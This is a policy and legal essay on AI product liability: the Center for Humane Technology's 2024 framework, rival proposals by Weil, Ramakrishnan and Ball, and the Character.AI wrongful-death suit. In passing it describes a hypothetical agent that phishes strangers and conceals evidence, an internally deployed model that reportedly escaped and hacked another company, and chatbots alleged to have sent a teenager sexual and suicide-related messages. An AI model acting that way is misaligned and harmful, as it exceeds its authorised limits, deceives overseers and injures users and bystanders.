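# The Center for Humane Technology's push for AI product liability

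## Why the Center for Humane Technology wants AI companies to be liable

The Center for Humane Technology is a US nonprofit that became known for criticizing social media. Since 2024 it has argued that the law should treat the riskiest AI systems as products and let the people they injure sue the companies that built them. Its best-known figures, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, host its podcast, while policy director Camille Carlton and senior policy analyst Pete Furlong work on liability. By its own account in *The AI Dilemma*, the Center took up AI in the spring of 2023, when people inside the industry came to it with concerns. It recognized the same competitive pressure, and the same business models that exploit human vulnerabilities, that it had spent years describing in social media. In the Center's 2026 podcast episode *Here's Our Roadmap to a Better AI Future*, Harris recalls that in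 2013 he and Raskin discussed the need for a "big tobacco trial" for social media. That trial took thirteen years to come, and the Center would like the rules for AI to be in place sooner.

### Negligence, strict liability and defective products

American courts decide most injury cases under tort law, which comes mostly from judges' decisions and varies by state. The default rule is negligence. According to legal scholar Bryan Choi's *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024), a plaintiff must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take the care a reasonably prudent person would have taken, and thereby caused an actual injury. Under strict liability, the plaintiff doesn't have to prove a lack of care, so someone who blasts with dynamite must pay for a neighbor's broken wall however carefully he set the charge.

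Product liability, the law that lets people harmed by an unsafe product recover from those who made or sold it, mixes the two. In *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, Catherine Sharkey (2024) describes its history as a series of responses to new technology. In the nineteenth century, only someone who had a contract with the seller could sue. Under that rule, a car dealer could have sued the manufacturer, but an injured driver could not. *MacPherson v. Buick* ended the rule early in the twentieth century. Mass production led to the next change. A customer injured when a soda bottle with a hairline crack exploded had little hope of finding out what had gone wrong on the assembly line, and by the 1960s courts were making manufacturers pay for injuries caused by such flaws even if no one had been careless.

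Strict liability suited products that departed from their intended design, but later plaintiffs challenged the design itself. A design defect is a danger present in every copy of a product, while a failure to warn leaves users unaware of a danger that adequate instructions or warnings would have reduced. Courts found strict liability harder to justify in these cases, and most now apply a risk-utility test to designs, weighing the harm a safer design would prevent against its cost and lost usefulness. If a redesign would prevent $10 million in expected injuries and cost $3 million, including engineering and the value of lost features, a jury could find the original design defective. If the redesign would prevent $3 million in injuries and cost $10 million, the maker would owe nothing under this test, even though people would still get hurt.

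This is close to asking whether the maker took reasonable care, as Choi and the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan both say, Ramakrishnan in his 2026 article *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. The point is easy to miss. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional that is wary of tort suits against software makers, opens by correcting an earlier installment that had described design-defect law as strict. In the form most courts would apply, product liability for AI would not make a company pay for every injury its system causes.

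Whether AI is a product is less clear. Courts long exempted services from strict liability to protect physicians, architects and others who sell judgment. Many also tied the word "product" to physical objects. Software fits neither category well. Information is also hard to classify. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, a federal appeals court rejected product liability claims by people who fell severely ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia. The court reasoned that the physical book might be a product, but the ideas in it were expression. Yet courts have treated aeronautical charts as products because pilots use them more like instruments.

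Judges in social media cases have split along the same lines. In 2023 a California state court held that the platforms were not products, while a federal court in the same state examined their features one by one and let product claims proceed. Sharkey would ask whether a thing is mass-produced and can cause widespread harm, rather than whether it is tangible. By that test, ChatGPT looks like a product because it starts out the same for everyone, while an agent tuned on one law firm's files looks more like a service.

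### The argument from incentives

The Center argues that intense competition among AI companies "inevitably erodes caution" and that, without liability standards, little deters them from rushing a badly designed system to market. It supports this mainly by analogy with social media. The lawsuits Ramakrishnan collects offer more direct evidence. Several complaints allege that OpenAI moved up the launch of its GPT-4o model to beat Google by one day and squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. OpenAI responds in one of the cases that it tested the model thoroughly. If the plaintiffs prove the allegation, they will have shown that competition overrode safety work at one company in one launch, which is roughly the effect the Center describes.

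The Center argues that people other than AI developers bear the consequences when AI fails. *A Framework for Incentivizing Responsible Artificial Intelligence Development and Use*, its 2024 legislative proposal, describes consumers as responsible for using AI safely without the information to do so, and business customers as liable for what developers upstream have built. It cites *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in which the user of an AI model paid and the developer did not, but the example is weak. The lawyers paid a penalty for filing invented precedents and then standing by them, and a rule about developers would hardly have excused that.

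The Center also overstates the gap in the law. Its *Policy in Action* says consumers have "no meaningful legal recourse" when an AI product harms them. Ordinary negligence law already applies to AI developers, as Ramakrishnan points out. But it protects people against purely financial or emotional injury only in narrow circumstances, so if a carelessly built sales agent defrauds a customer, the customer may have no claim against anyone.

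The cost premise also faces an economic objection. Users who get hurt can leave for a competitor, which gives a company some reason to protect them. Gabriel Weil concedes this in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), which defends stricter rules than the Center's, and rests his own argument on bystanders, who are not customers and so cannot leave. The Center would have to answer that users cannot see the risk when they choose a product. That is plausible for a chatbot whose effects build up over months, but less so for a coding tool that visibly breaks things.

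The Center says developers should pay for harm, rather than the businesses that deploy their systems, because developers understand the systems best and can prevent harm at the least cost to society. Lawyers call such a party the cheapest cost avoider. Sharkey finds that courts already reason this way. When a pedestrian hit by a Lyft driver sued, a Florida court treated the Lyft app as a product, in part because the company was best placed to control the danger of the app distracting drivers.

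Choi notes that strict liability draws out safety knowledge only if the company has it or can get it at reasonable cost. If developers do not know how to prevent a harm cheaply, liability is just a penalty. Carlton herself says in the podcast that many companies cannot fully explain why their systems behave as they do. That supports her call for transparency, but it also casts some doubt on the claim that developers can readily prevent the harm. The Center could reply that developers may still know far more than anyone else, and that they choose whether to release a poorly understood system. Ramakrishnan adds that courts can find a release negligent when the remaining risk is too high, even if no further precaution was available.

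The Center concludes from these premises that liability would give companies a financial reason to make their products safe. It argues that a company that expects to bear the cost of injuries will test earlier and spend more on prevention, which will create a market for auditing and monitoring tools. Legislators would not need to write detailed technical rules that go out of date. The Center promotes this advantage in the title of an October 2025 essay, "AI Product Liability: The Light-Touch Law with Heavyweight Impact". Furlong also says in the podcast that this kind of accountability leaves little need for "really prescriptive regulation".

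Weil makes the best argument for liability. People disagree widely about how dangerous AI is, and a regulator has to settle that dispute before setting a standard. A liability rule doesn't require settling it, because how much companies pay depends on how dangerous their systems turn out to be.

### The limits of suing after the fact

A lawsuit requires proof as well as an injury. Weil imagines a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent steals strangers' identities through phishing emails, which it rates as the easiest method, and hides the evidence. To win a negligence case, a victim would have to identify a specific precaution that the developer failed to take and that would have prevented the theft. That may be impossible when nobody can trace the system's actions step by step.

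Ramakrishnan thinks courts can cope when causation is hard to prove, because they have done so before. When a manufacturer fails to warn, many courts presume that the victim would have heeded a warning. In asbestos cases, courts let workers recover damages without showing which company's fibers had made them ill. But courts tend to be lenient when there is strong evidence of carelessness, so this helps least when the developer's conduct is hardest to uncover.

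Liability may also discourage companies from looking for danger. A developer that tests its model and records the risks gives future plaintiffs written evidence, and perhaps grounds for punitive damages. Ramakrishnan considers this a serious defect of tort law for AI, because society depends on developers to discover the risks. Sharkey argues nearly the opposite, saying that the threat of lawsuits pushes drug manufacturers to keep monitoring their products after sale and to report new hazards. But drug companies must also satisfy the Food and Drug Administration, which requires clinical trials before approval and label changes afterward. Her example therefore shows liability working alongside a regulator. She recommends the same combination for AI in the long run, with product liability filling in until the regulation is in place. The Center also wants testing before release, so its program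 must include more than its "light touch".

Very large harms pose a different problem, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer worth $5 billion faces a 2 percent risk of causing $200 billion in damage and can pay for one of three safety regimes. The last two columns below follow from his figures.

| Safety regime | Cost | Remaining risk | Expected harm | Developer's cost plus expected payout under strict liability |
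|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive regime is best for society, but the basic one is best for the developer, which can lose only its $5 billion. Under a negligence rule, a court excuses any developer that took reasonable care. If reasonable care means the advanced regime, the developer upgrades, because spending $50 million frees it from liability that it would otherwise expect to cost $60 million. If reasonable care means the comprehensive regime, the developer stays with the basic one, because $200 million is more than it would expect to lose. Ramakrishnan says negligence gives developers a significant incentive to adopt either of the costlier regimes,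 but in purely financial terms his numbers support this only for the advanced one. The risk-utility test also excuses a reasonable design, so it should provide most of the same incentive to adopt the advanced regime but not make the comprehensive one worthwhile for the developer.

As a remedy, Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* proposes charging developers for the uninsurable risk when a system causes a smaller, related harm. This works only if smaller accidents happen before catastrophes. In a theoretical study, the economists Chen and Hua find that liability cannot make research into reducing extreme risks fully efficient, and that regulation limiting those risks can do better.

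The opposite worry is that liability will deter too much. *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes* (Daniel Lyons, 2025), an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that the threat of litigation makes companies hesitate to use AI even where it would be fairer than the people it replaces, and that only large firms can afford the audits and lawyers. Lyons offers no measurements. He objects to laws such as Colorado's, which put duties on businesses that use AI for decisions about jobs or loans, but he accepts that ordinary negligence law should apply. The Center's proposal answers part of his complaint, because it applies mainly to developers and would exempt small businesses that only deploy AI. But it is still specific to AI and covers many of the same high-risk decisions.

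Weil replies that if AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, companies will build it even when they must pay for the damage, just as steelmakers can pay for their pollution. Ramakrishnan's objection to strict liability is harder to dismiss. Developers receive only part of the benefit their models create, so if they must pay for all of the harm, they may hold back a model whose total benefits exceed its total costs. A risk-utility test can take those benefits into account because it weighs a product's usefulness.

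### Judging the product or the people who built it

Choi would rather have courts judge developers' conduct. He argues that looking for a defect in the system lets engineers dissociate themselves from the harm, and that treating the system as a finished product encourages companies to disown whatever happens after release. He would ask how carefully people designed, tested and maintained the system, perhaps judging them by the accepted customs of their field, as courts judge doctors. Sharkey prefers product liability because those practices are often opaque, while the product can be examined. She also denies that the duty ends at release, since manufacturers can already be required to warn about dangers they learn of after a sale.

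Ramakrishnan objects that product liability covers too little, because it applies only when someone sells or distributes a product commercially. It would not cover a thief who steals a poorly guarded model and uses it to kill, or a model that does damage while its developer is using it internally. Negligence covers both. He notes that one internally deployed model has already escaped and hacked into another company. He would strengthen negligence law by letting a jury infer carelessness from a sufficiently egregious malfunction, such as a chatbot urging a child toward suicide, without further proof of what the developer did wrong.

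He is open to product liability for some malfunctions, as a supplement to negligence. Sharkey, in more recent work with Kenneth Abraham, also assigns some AI harms to negligence and others to product law. The Center's own proposal defines the developer's duty as reasonable care, so the two camps differ less than their labels suggest. The Center uses the word "product" mostly to help an injured person get past the initial question of whether software can be defective at all.

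## What the 2024 framework would require

Casey Mock, then the Center's policy director, introduced the framework on September 13, 2024, in the podcast episode *AI Is Moving Fast. We Need Laws that Will Too*. The framework is an outline for Congress, which would have to settle many of the details in a bill. For example, the Center concedes that the harms covered still need clearer definition, and suggests they could include physical injury, discrimination and helping someone break the law.

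### Which systems and companies it covers

A system can count as inherently dangerous AI because of what it can do or because of how people use it. For capability, the Center borrows the term "dual-use foundation model" from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order (Federal Register, 2023) defines this as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The model must also be good, or easily modified to become good, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The order's examples are helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating cyberattacks and evading human control. A model with safeguards against such uses still meets the definition.

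President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, as The White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025) confirms. Congress could copy the order's definition into a statute because it makes sense on its own, but a bill that only cited the order would refer to a revoked document. The revocation doesn't affect the Center's definition of AI itself, which comes from the U.S. Code.

The revocation does more damage to the testing and reporting requirements that accompanied the definition than to the definition itself. The order required developers of these models to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, and directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write guidance for those tests. The Center's disclosure rules rely on that guidance. A later order in the Federal Register (2025) directed officials to review everything agencies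 had done under the old one.

The order that President Trump signed in June 2026 does not provide a usable replacement either. It refers to a "covered frontier model" but, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), leaves the definition to a classified benchmarking process for cyber capabilities. A jury could hardly apply a classified test, and a test of cyber capabilities could miss a model that helps people make biological weapons.

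Size is also a poor guide to danger. NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications and information agency, notes that people in AI often use "foundation model" without any minimum number of parameters. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, objects to model-based thresholds in general. Developers change their models almost weekly, he points out, and many thresholds written before the arrival of reasoning models would have missed them. He would regulate the company instead. The Center's answer is to cover smaller models as well when people use them for high-risk purposes, of which it lists six:

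- making decisions that significantly affect someone's access to health care, insurance, credit, housing, education, employment or the criminal justice system;
- sorting people by sensitive traits such as race or religion;
- running critical infrastructure;
- operating in vehicles, medical devices or a product's safety system;
- influencing elections or voters;
- collecting biometric data without consent.

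None of these mentions companionship. But every use listed except biometric collection only has to be reasonably foreseeable, so a general-purpose model might qualify because insurers will predictably use it to handle claims. In an endnote, the Center admits that foreseeability may be hard to prove when the technology changes so fast. The Center suggests letting a federal agency define it by rule, which would bring back some of the detailed rulemaking that liability is supposed to make unnecessary.

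A developer is anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system, even for internal use. A deployer uses or operates one, and takes on a developer's responsibilities if it makes material changes. Small businesses, as the Small Business Administration defines them for each industry, do not count as deployers, but they can still be developers. A ten-person clinic that buys a diagnostic system would be exempt, but a startup of the same size that retrains a model to build one would probably have the same duties as a large company. The Center does not explain how much retraining counts as a material change.

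### The developer's duty of care

Developers would owe their customers reasonable care in designing a system and warning about its dangers, and would have to allow for foreseeable misuse. A claimant would have to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that the system was "unreasonably unsafe" in its design or its warnings and that this caused the harm. The Center proposes no other basis for liability. It leaves out products that depart from their intended design, but this omission matters little for software because copies are almost identical.

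The Center would apply the risk-utility test to a system's design as it stood when the system was released. Useful evidence would include whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, whether it would have created new dangers, which precautions are common in similar systems (such as prompt filters), and what warnings the developer gave.

In *Prentis v. Yale Manufacturing Co.* (1984), a case about a forklift, the Michigan Supreme Court adopted much the same test, which Justice Boyle called a form of negligence. Her reasons for requiring fault don't all apply equally well to AI. One is that a verdict against a design condemns the whole product line, which is just as true of a model that answers millions of people. But she also endorsed the argument that designs come from deliberate, documentable decisions, so plaintiffs can use pretrial discovery to learn what went wrong. AI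 developers decide what to train on and when to release, but not most of what a model learns, and there may be no document that explains one harmful answer.

A developer's warnings would be inadequate if it could and should have given the warning that the claimant says was missing. The court would consider whether likely users already understood the danger, whether the warning used plain language, and whether the developer could have known of the danger, for example through red-teaming. Because developers would be judged on what they could have found out, they would gain less by refusing to test, which partly answers the worry that liability discourages companies from looking for dangers.

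The developer's duty continues after release. If a reasonably prudent developer would have learned of a new danger, the developer must make reasonable efforts to issue updates or recalls, advise deployers and explain the risk to users. But it can't recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. Ball argues that any liability regime would in practice be strict for such models, because a developer that keeps its model on its own servers can always take more precautions. However, the Center's design test also includes lost usefulness, and these models are useful partly because people are free to modify them.

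Two gaps remain. The Center's definition of a developer includes companies that use AI internally, which partly answers Ramakrishnan's complaint that product liability doesn't cover models nobody sells. But both safety tests examine the product at its release, and a model that escapes during internal testing has not been released. The Center also says developers owe the duty to consumers and users, although the tests refer only to a "claimant". Someone whose insurer uses AI to deny treatment is neither the software's customer nor its user. Unless a bill made clear that such people can sue, it could exclude many of those harmed by the uses the Center lists.

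### Testing, disclosure and enforcement

The preventive half of the framework applies even if nobody gets hurt. A developer would have to document testing at least as stringent as the latest version of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, reduce risks as far as possible, consider alternatives and tell deployers about vulnerabilities. NIST published its framework before the 2023 order, so it does not depend on the order. But it is voluntary guidance on managing risk and sets no passing standard, so a court would have to decide what "at least as stringent" means.

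The developer would also publish an AI Data Sheet, which the Center models on the safety sheets for hazardous chemicals. It would cover the system's intended uses, the sources and volume of its training data, the foreseeable risks, the results of red-teaming and what the developer did about any problems found. Developers of dual-use foundation models would register their sheets with the Department of Commerce. For every covered system, the sheet would form part of the terms and conditions, and users could rely on it when deciding whether the system suited their purpose. If a sheet wrongly described a system as fit for sorting emergency patients, a hospital could use that written statement against the developer.

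Disclosure matters because people harmed by an AI system often have no proof of it or do not even realize it, as NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024) explains. Disclosure can also show companies what a defensible process looks like. A Data Sheet would help a patient who knew which AI system to look up, but she would not learn from it alone that her insurer had used the system.

The Center offers developers some protection from liability in exchange for these steps. Developers and deployers that comply would receive a rebuttable presumption that they acted reasonably, and deployers that kept to a product's terms of use would get further protection. Enforcement would work as follows:

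| Who could sue | Whom | For what |
|---|---|---|
| Any person, including a company | Developers | Damages or a court order |
| The Attorney General | Developers and deployers | Violations, including civil penalties |
| The Department of Commerce | Developers and deployers | A court order to meet the preventive requirements |

The Center calls the private right of action "limited", but its only clear limit is that private parties cannot use it against deployers. The enforcement clause neither caps damages nor sets a minimum loss. Read literally, it would let someone who suffered no harm sue over a missing Data Sheet, though federal courts would still require a concrete injury. If the Center means the presumption to be the limit, it would restrain lawsuits only against companies that comply.

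### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures, that a system decides whether 2 million people can get certain kinds of health care. Each person has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of being wrongly refused, and each wrongful refusal does $1 million of harm. That makes 20 expected wrongful refusals and $20 million of expected harm a year. A safer design would prevent 60 percent of the harm, or $12 million a year, and would cost $8 million a year, including the value of lost usefulness.

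The original design fails the test because $12 million is more than $8 million. The other $8 million of harm does not count against it because it would happen under either design.

Each claimant must still connect her own injury to the design. If records show which refusals the safer system would have avoided, 12 people can recover. If nobody can tell, each of the 20 can argue that the safer design had a 60 percent chance of sparing her. A court that accepted this statistic as proof would make the developer pay $20 million for $12 million of preventable harm. A safer design that prevented 45 percent of the harm would still be worth its cost, but under the same reasoning all 20 would recover nothing.

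The developer's incentive to redesign depends on how many people sue successfully. If it bears the full $8 million cost of the redesign, and ignoring legal fees, it saves money by keeping the old design when fewer than eight people a year win damages. That could easily happen when patients do not know that software made the decision. The Attorney General's power to seek penalties would then matter more than the private right of action.

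If the developer has done the required testing and published an accurate Data Sheet, the court presumes that it took reasonable care. A claimant responds with an expert who estimates that the redesign would prevent $12 million of harm and cost $8 million. If the jury believes the expert, the claimant has rebutted the presumption and wins as before.

The presumption seems to add little, because the claimant already had to prove that the design was unreasonably unsafe. Under the default rule in federal courts, a presumption requires the other side to produce evidence but does not change who has to persuade the jury. A claimant with no evidence would have lost without the presumption. Presumptions have more effect when they favor the party with the burden of proof, as when courts presume that a victim would have heeded a warning.

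This presumption could still make some difference because it might block Ramakrishnan's proposal to let juries infer carelessness from an egregious malfunction alone. Jurors might also treat it as an official endorsement of the developer, and lawyers who get paid only if they win might turn down cases against companies that comply. Congress could strengthen the presumption by requiring clear and convincing evidence to overcome it. Suppose a claimant had to show that a redesign would cost less than $12 million, and experts' estimates ranged from $5 million to $14 million. If the jury thought the cost was probably below $12 million but wasn't nearly sure, the claimant would lose under the higher standard.

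The conditions for earning the presumption cause another problem because they include reducing risks as far as possible and considering alternatives. A claimant could argue that a developer who rejected this redesign never met them. The court would then have to decide whether the design was reasonable before deciding whether to presume it reasonable.

### The "inherently dangerous" label

The label suggests strict liability, which applies to activities such as blasting that remain dangerous even when people are careful. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, similarly declares the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous and makes developers liable for catastrophic harm regardless of fault. In its one-page case for the bill, the Future of Life Institute (2026) argues that victims cannot prove negligence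 when only the companies have access to the evidence.

The Center combines its label of inherent danger with a duty of reasonable care. This has some precedent, because even before *MacPherson v. Buick* courts let people who had no contract with the maker of inherently dangerous goods, such as mislabeled poison, sue for negligence. But the label does not suit much of what the Center covers, such as software that screens job applicants, which careful design can make much less harmful. The label suits dual-use foundation models better, but there it weakens the case for a reasonable-care standard. If these models remain seriously dangerous after every sensible precaution, victims of a disaster could go uncompensated because the developer had been careful.

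### What *Mata v. Avianca* decided

The Center argues that courts need legislative help to resolve these questions. Its evidence is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which lawyers cited invented precedents and paid a penalty that the Center describes as damages.

Roberto Mata sued an airline after a metal serving cart hit his knee, and his lawyers got the precedents from ChatGPT. According to Judge Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023), there is nothing inherently improper about using a reliable AI tool for legal work. Castel punished the lawyers for bad faith, partly because one of them falsely claimed to be on vacation to get more time. The $5,000 penalty he imposed in *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.* (2023) was payable to the court, so it was not damages. Because the order resolved the lawyers' misconduct and not a claim against OpenAI, it cannot show that courts are unable to handle such a claim.

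*Mata* would better illustrate failure to warn. One of the lawyers testified that he had not realized ChatGPT could make up cases. If many users in early 2023 were also unaware of this, a claimant could reasonably ask whether OpenAI had warned them well enough. But the lawyers themselves would have trouble blaming a missing warning for their own bad faith.

### Certification instead of a presumption

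Ball would offer developers a much larger reward. A government commission would license private bodies to set safety standards, and developers could volunteer for certification and yearly audits. Nobody could sue a certified developer in tort for harm that others caused by misusing its models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. If a certifier was negligent, the commission could revoke its license and every company it had certified would lose protection, which would give developers a reason to avoid the most lenient certifier.

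The Center expects developers to guard against foreseeable misuse. Ball doubts that this duty can have any limit, because intelligence underlies everything people do and almost any misuse of it is therefore foreseeable. He compares AI with telephone and electricity networks, whose operators are not liable for their customers' crimes. But under the Center's tests, a claimant must show both that the misuse was foreseeable and that a safer design or a better warning was worth providing. A telephone company cannot stop a fraudulent call without listening in, whereas an AI developer can often train a model to refuse to write a phishing email. Under Ball's plan, a phishing victim could sue only the fraudster, even if the developer had carelessly failed to train the model to refuse.

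Ball is more persuasive about the cost of lawsuits. He reports that only about half of the money awarded in tort cases reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85 percent in the federal program for vaccine injuries. The patients in the example would therefore receive about $10 million of a $20 million tort payout. His plan would not change this for them, because its protection covers only misuse and the insurer is using the system as intended.

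He also considers offering a rebuttable presumption instead of immunity, but expects that some companies might then decline to join, which would be a serious problem for a voluntary program. The Center can offer a weaker reward because its testing and disclosure rules are compulsory, if the Department of Commerce is willing to enforce them.

Both plans risk rewarding superficial compliance. NTIA cites a warning about "liability-washing", in which companies commission audits to escape liability. Ball's plan makes this more tempting because it offers immunity, whereas the Center's offers only a presumption, which a claimant could overcome by proving that the developer had been careless. Under Ball's plan, a victim of misuse would have to show gross negligence or worse, or wait for someone to revoke the certification.

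## The Character.AI lawsuit and whether a chatbot is a product

Sewell Setzer III, of Florida, started using the Character.AI app in April 2023, at age fourteen, and died by suicide in February 2024. Users of the app talk with chatbots, called Characters, that play fictional figures, celebrities or professionals. The app was rated for ages twelve and up until August 2024. Sewell's mother, Megan Garcia, sued in federal court in October 2024. According to Tech Justice Law's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders*, an account by her lawyers, it was the first wrongful death suit against an AI chatbot company.

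Garcia alleges that Sewell became dependent on chatbots modeled on *Game of Thrones* characters, one of which professed love for him. He withdrew from his family and quit his basketball team. His therapist, who didn't know about the app, suspected social media was the cause.

Garcia sued Character.AI's developer, Character Technologies, along with its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. The founders had worked on chatbots at Google, which later supplied the startup with computing power. In August 2024 Google rehired them as part of a $2.7 billion deal to license the startup's model. Garcia's claims included strict product liability for defective design and failure to warn, negligence, and deceptive trade practices.

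### What the Center contributed

The Center was an expert consultant to Garcia's lawyers. According to its *Litigation Case Study*, it researched the app's design and the psychological risks of similar chatbots, and taught the legal team how the technology works. It also helped shape the argument that the race to build more capable AI had driven the company's design choices, which applies the argument from incentives to one company. The Center says its research showed that Sewell's experience "wasn't a one-off". That may be right, but the Center did the research for one side, and the case ended before a trial could test it.

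The Center's role in other lawsuits is less clear. The case study mentions later suits against Character.AI in Texas, where other families sued in December 2024, and one against OpenAI, presumably *Raine v. OpenAI*, which the parents of sixteen-year-old Adam Raine filed in August 2025. It describes the Center as a consultant only in Garcia's suit, but since the case study is about that one suit, it doesn't show that the Center stayed out of the others.

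### Is the app a product or a service?

The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they plausibly amount to a legal claim. One of their two main defenses was that Character.AI is a service, so product liability cannot apply to it. Florida's strict liability rule covers only a "product". The legal text the state follows doesn't define the word, and its examples are objects such as cars, water heaters and chairs.

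A good deal of precedent favored the defendants. Besides the mushroom encyclopedia case, courts had refused to apply product liability to *Dungeons & Dragons* books, to a video game that a mother blamed for the stabbing of her son, and to the ideas in games, films and websites that plaintiffs blamed for a series of killings. These cases look a lot like Garcia's, since in each someone blamed a death or injury on fiction.

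In May 2025, Conway ruled in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, that Character.AI is a product insofar as Garcia's claims arise from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". She followed the Florida court that had treated the Lyft app as a product. She also cited a similar analysis of the dating app Grindr, but that analysis was only a recommendation to another judge, who had not adopted it when the parties ended the case.

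The table sorts Garcia's complaints as Conway did. The last column is an assessment and not part of her order.

| Complaint | Conway's category | Must a jury judge what the Characters wrote? |
|---|---|---|
| The app did not confirm users' ages | Design | Only to see why age mattered |
| Users had no way to report problems | Design | Only to see what they would have reported |
| Characters imitated human mannerisms | Design | Partly: "Uhm" is text, but the animated typing dots are not |
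| Users could not exclude indecent content | Design | Yes, to decide what is indecent |
| Characters held sexual conversations with Sewell | Content | Yes |
| Characters made remarks about suicide | Content | Yes |

The law professor Eric Goldman thinks the distinction is illusory. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, he argues that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does, and that design choices are part of a developer's expression. He would never classify intangible things as products. The third and fourth rows partly support him. The distinction holds up better in the first two, because a jury could fault a company for not finding out which users were children without condemning any idea.

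Causation is harder to prove for those two rows. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects, but Garcia would have had to prove that at trial. An age check that only enforced the app's rating would have let a fourteen-year-old in, so to win on this point she would have needed to show that a reasonable design would have set a higher age limit or given teenagers a safer version.

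Goldman adds that an app cannot be defective for lacking age checks if the First Amendment bars the government from requiring them. That argument weakened in June 2025, when the Supreme Court's decision in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites, though a chatbot app that is mostly not pornographic is a different case.

Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app, but Conway let Garcia proceed against the company, partly on the theory that it had supplied a component. Goldman worries that this could make any company that provides a language model strictly liable for whatever others build with it. The Center wants upstream developers to be responsible too, but its 2024 framework would hold them only to reasonable care.

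### Is the output protected speech?

The other defense would have ended the whole case if it had succeeded. The defendants argued that users have a First Amendment right to receive what the Characters write. *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* (Bomboy, 2025), published shortly before the ruling, describes the arguments. Character Technologies said this right applies whatever the source of the speech. Garcia's lawyers answered that speech requires a human who intends to express something. They cited a 1980s decision in which an appeals court declined to hear a free-speech claim on behalf of Blackie the Talking Cat. The company replied that the decision's humorous footnote about the cat had nothing to do with listeners' rights.

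Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, much as the Supreme Court once let a beer vendor assert the rights of young men who wanted to buy beer. But the company still had to show that its chatbots' output was speech. It compared its Characters to the computer-controlled figures in video games, which the First Amendment protects. Conway found the comparison undeveloped, because the Supreme Court had protected games for communicating ideas, and the defendants hadn't explained how a language model does the same. She also relied on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who wondered whether any human makes an expressive choice when a platform lets a language model decide which posts are hateful. Conway concluded that she was "not prepared to hold" that the output is speech "at this stage".

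The judge agreed with the defendants that the intent test Garcia proposed comes from cases about expressive conduct, such as flag burning, and she left for later the final answer on whether chatbot outputs are speech. Her ruling is narrower than some accounts of it, including Tech Justice Law's, which reports her as concluding that chatbot outputs lack the human intent that speech requires.

Goldman considers even the narrower version plainly wrong. He argues that words strung together are speech and that the only open question is who is speaking. He points out that companies have their own free-speech rights, that Barrett was writing only for herself, and that Conway did not discuss an Illinois ruling that had rejected similar claims about the game Roblox on First Amendment grounds. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, the free-speech group FIRE calls Conway's analysis cursory and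 says the First Amendment has barred comparable suits against other media for decades.

The critics have the stronger argument about whether a chatbot's output is speech. If it were not, the First Amendment might not stop a government from dictating what chatbots tell people about politics. But calling it speech would not necessarily have ended Garcia's case, since courts hold people liable for fraud even though fraud consists of words. If Conway had called the output speech, a court would have had to decide which claims punish the expression of ideas. Claims about missing age checks would probably survive more easily than claims about what a Character wrote, so the free-speech dispute depends on much the same distinction as the product dispute.

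### What the ruling left undecided

Conway did not find that the app was defective or that it caused Sewell's death, and her order doesn't bind other courts. Some claims went forward on very limited allegations. For failure to warn, it was enough that Garcia said she would have kept her son off the app had she known of the dangers. The Center's case study overstates the ruling when it says it "pierced the corporate veil" to keep the founders in the case. Conway had only given Garcia time to gather evidence on whether the court had jurisdiction over them, and they could object again after 90 days.

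The negligence claim survived too, and it didn't depend on whether the app is a product. Florida law ordinarily holds someone responsible for another person's suicide only if they had custody or control of that person, and Garcia conceded that the defendants had no physical custody of Sewell. But Conway held that the defendants, by releasing the app, had created a foreseeable risk that they were in a position to control. So Garcia would have had a case even if the service defense had succeeded, which is further evidence against the Center's claim that consumers have no meaningful recourse.

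No appeals court reviewed any of this. A January 2026 court filing shows that Garcia had reached a settlement with all the remaining defendants, who also settled four other cases, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The court dismissed her suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

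Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* emphasizes high development costs, so lawsuits alone don't explain the failure. The company owes more than $50 million, and the opening bid in its planned auction is $20 million. Unless the auction brings in much more, anyone with a new claim against the company might recover little, as in Ramakrishnan's example. It then matters a great deal whether a plaintiff can also recover money from a backer like Google.

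### The same question in later cases

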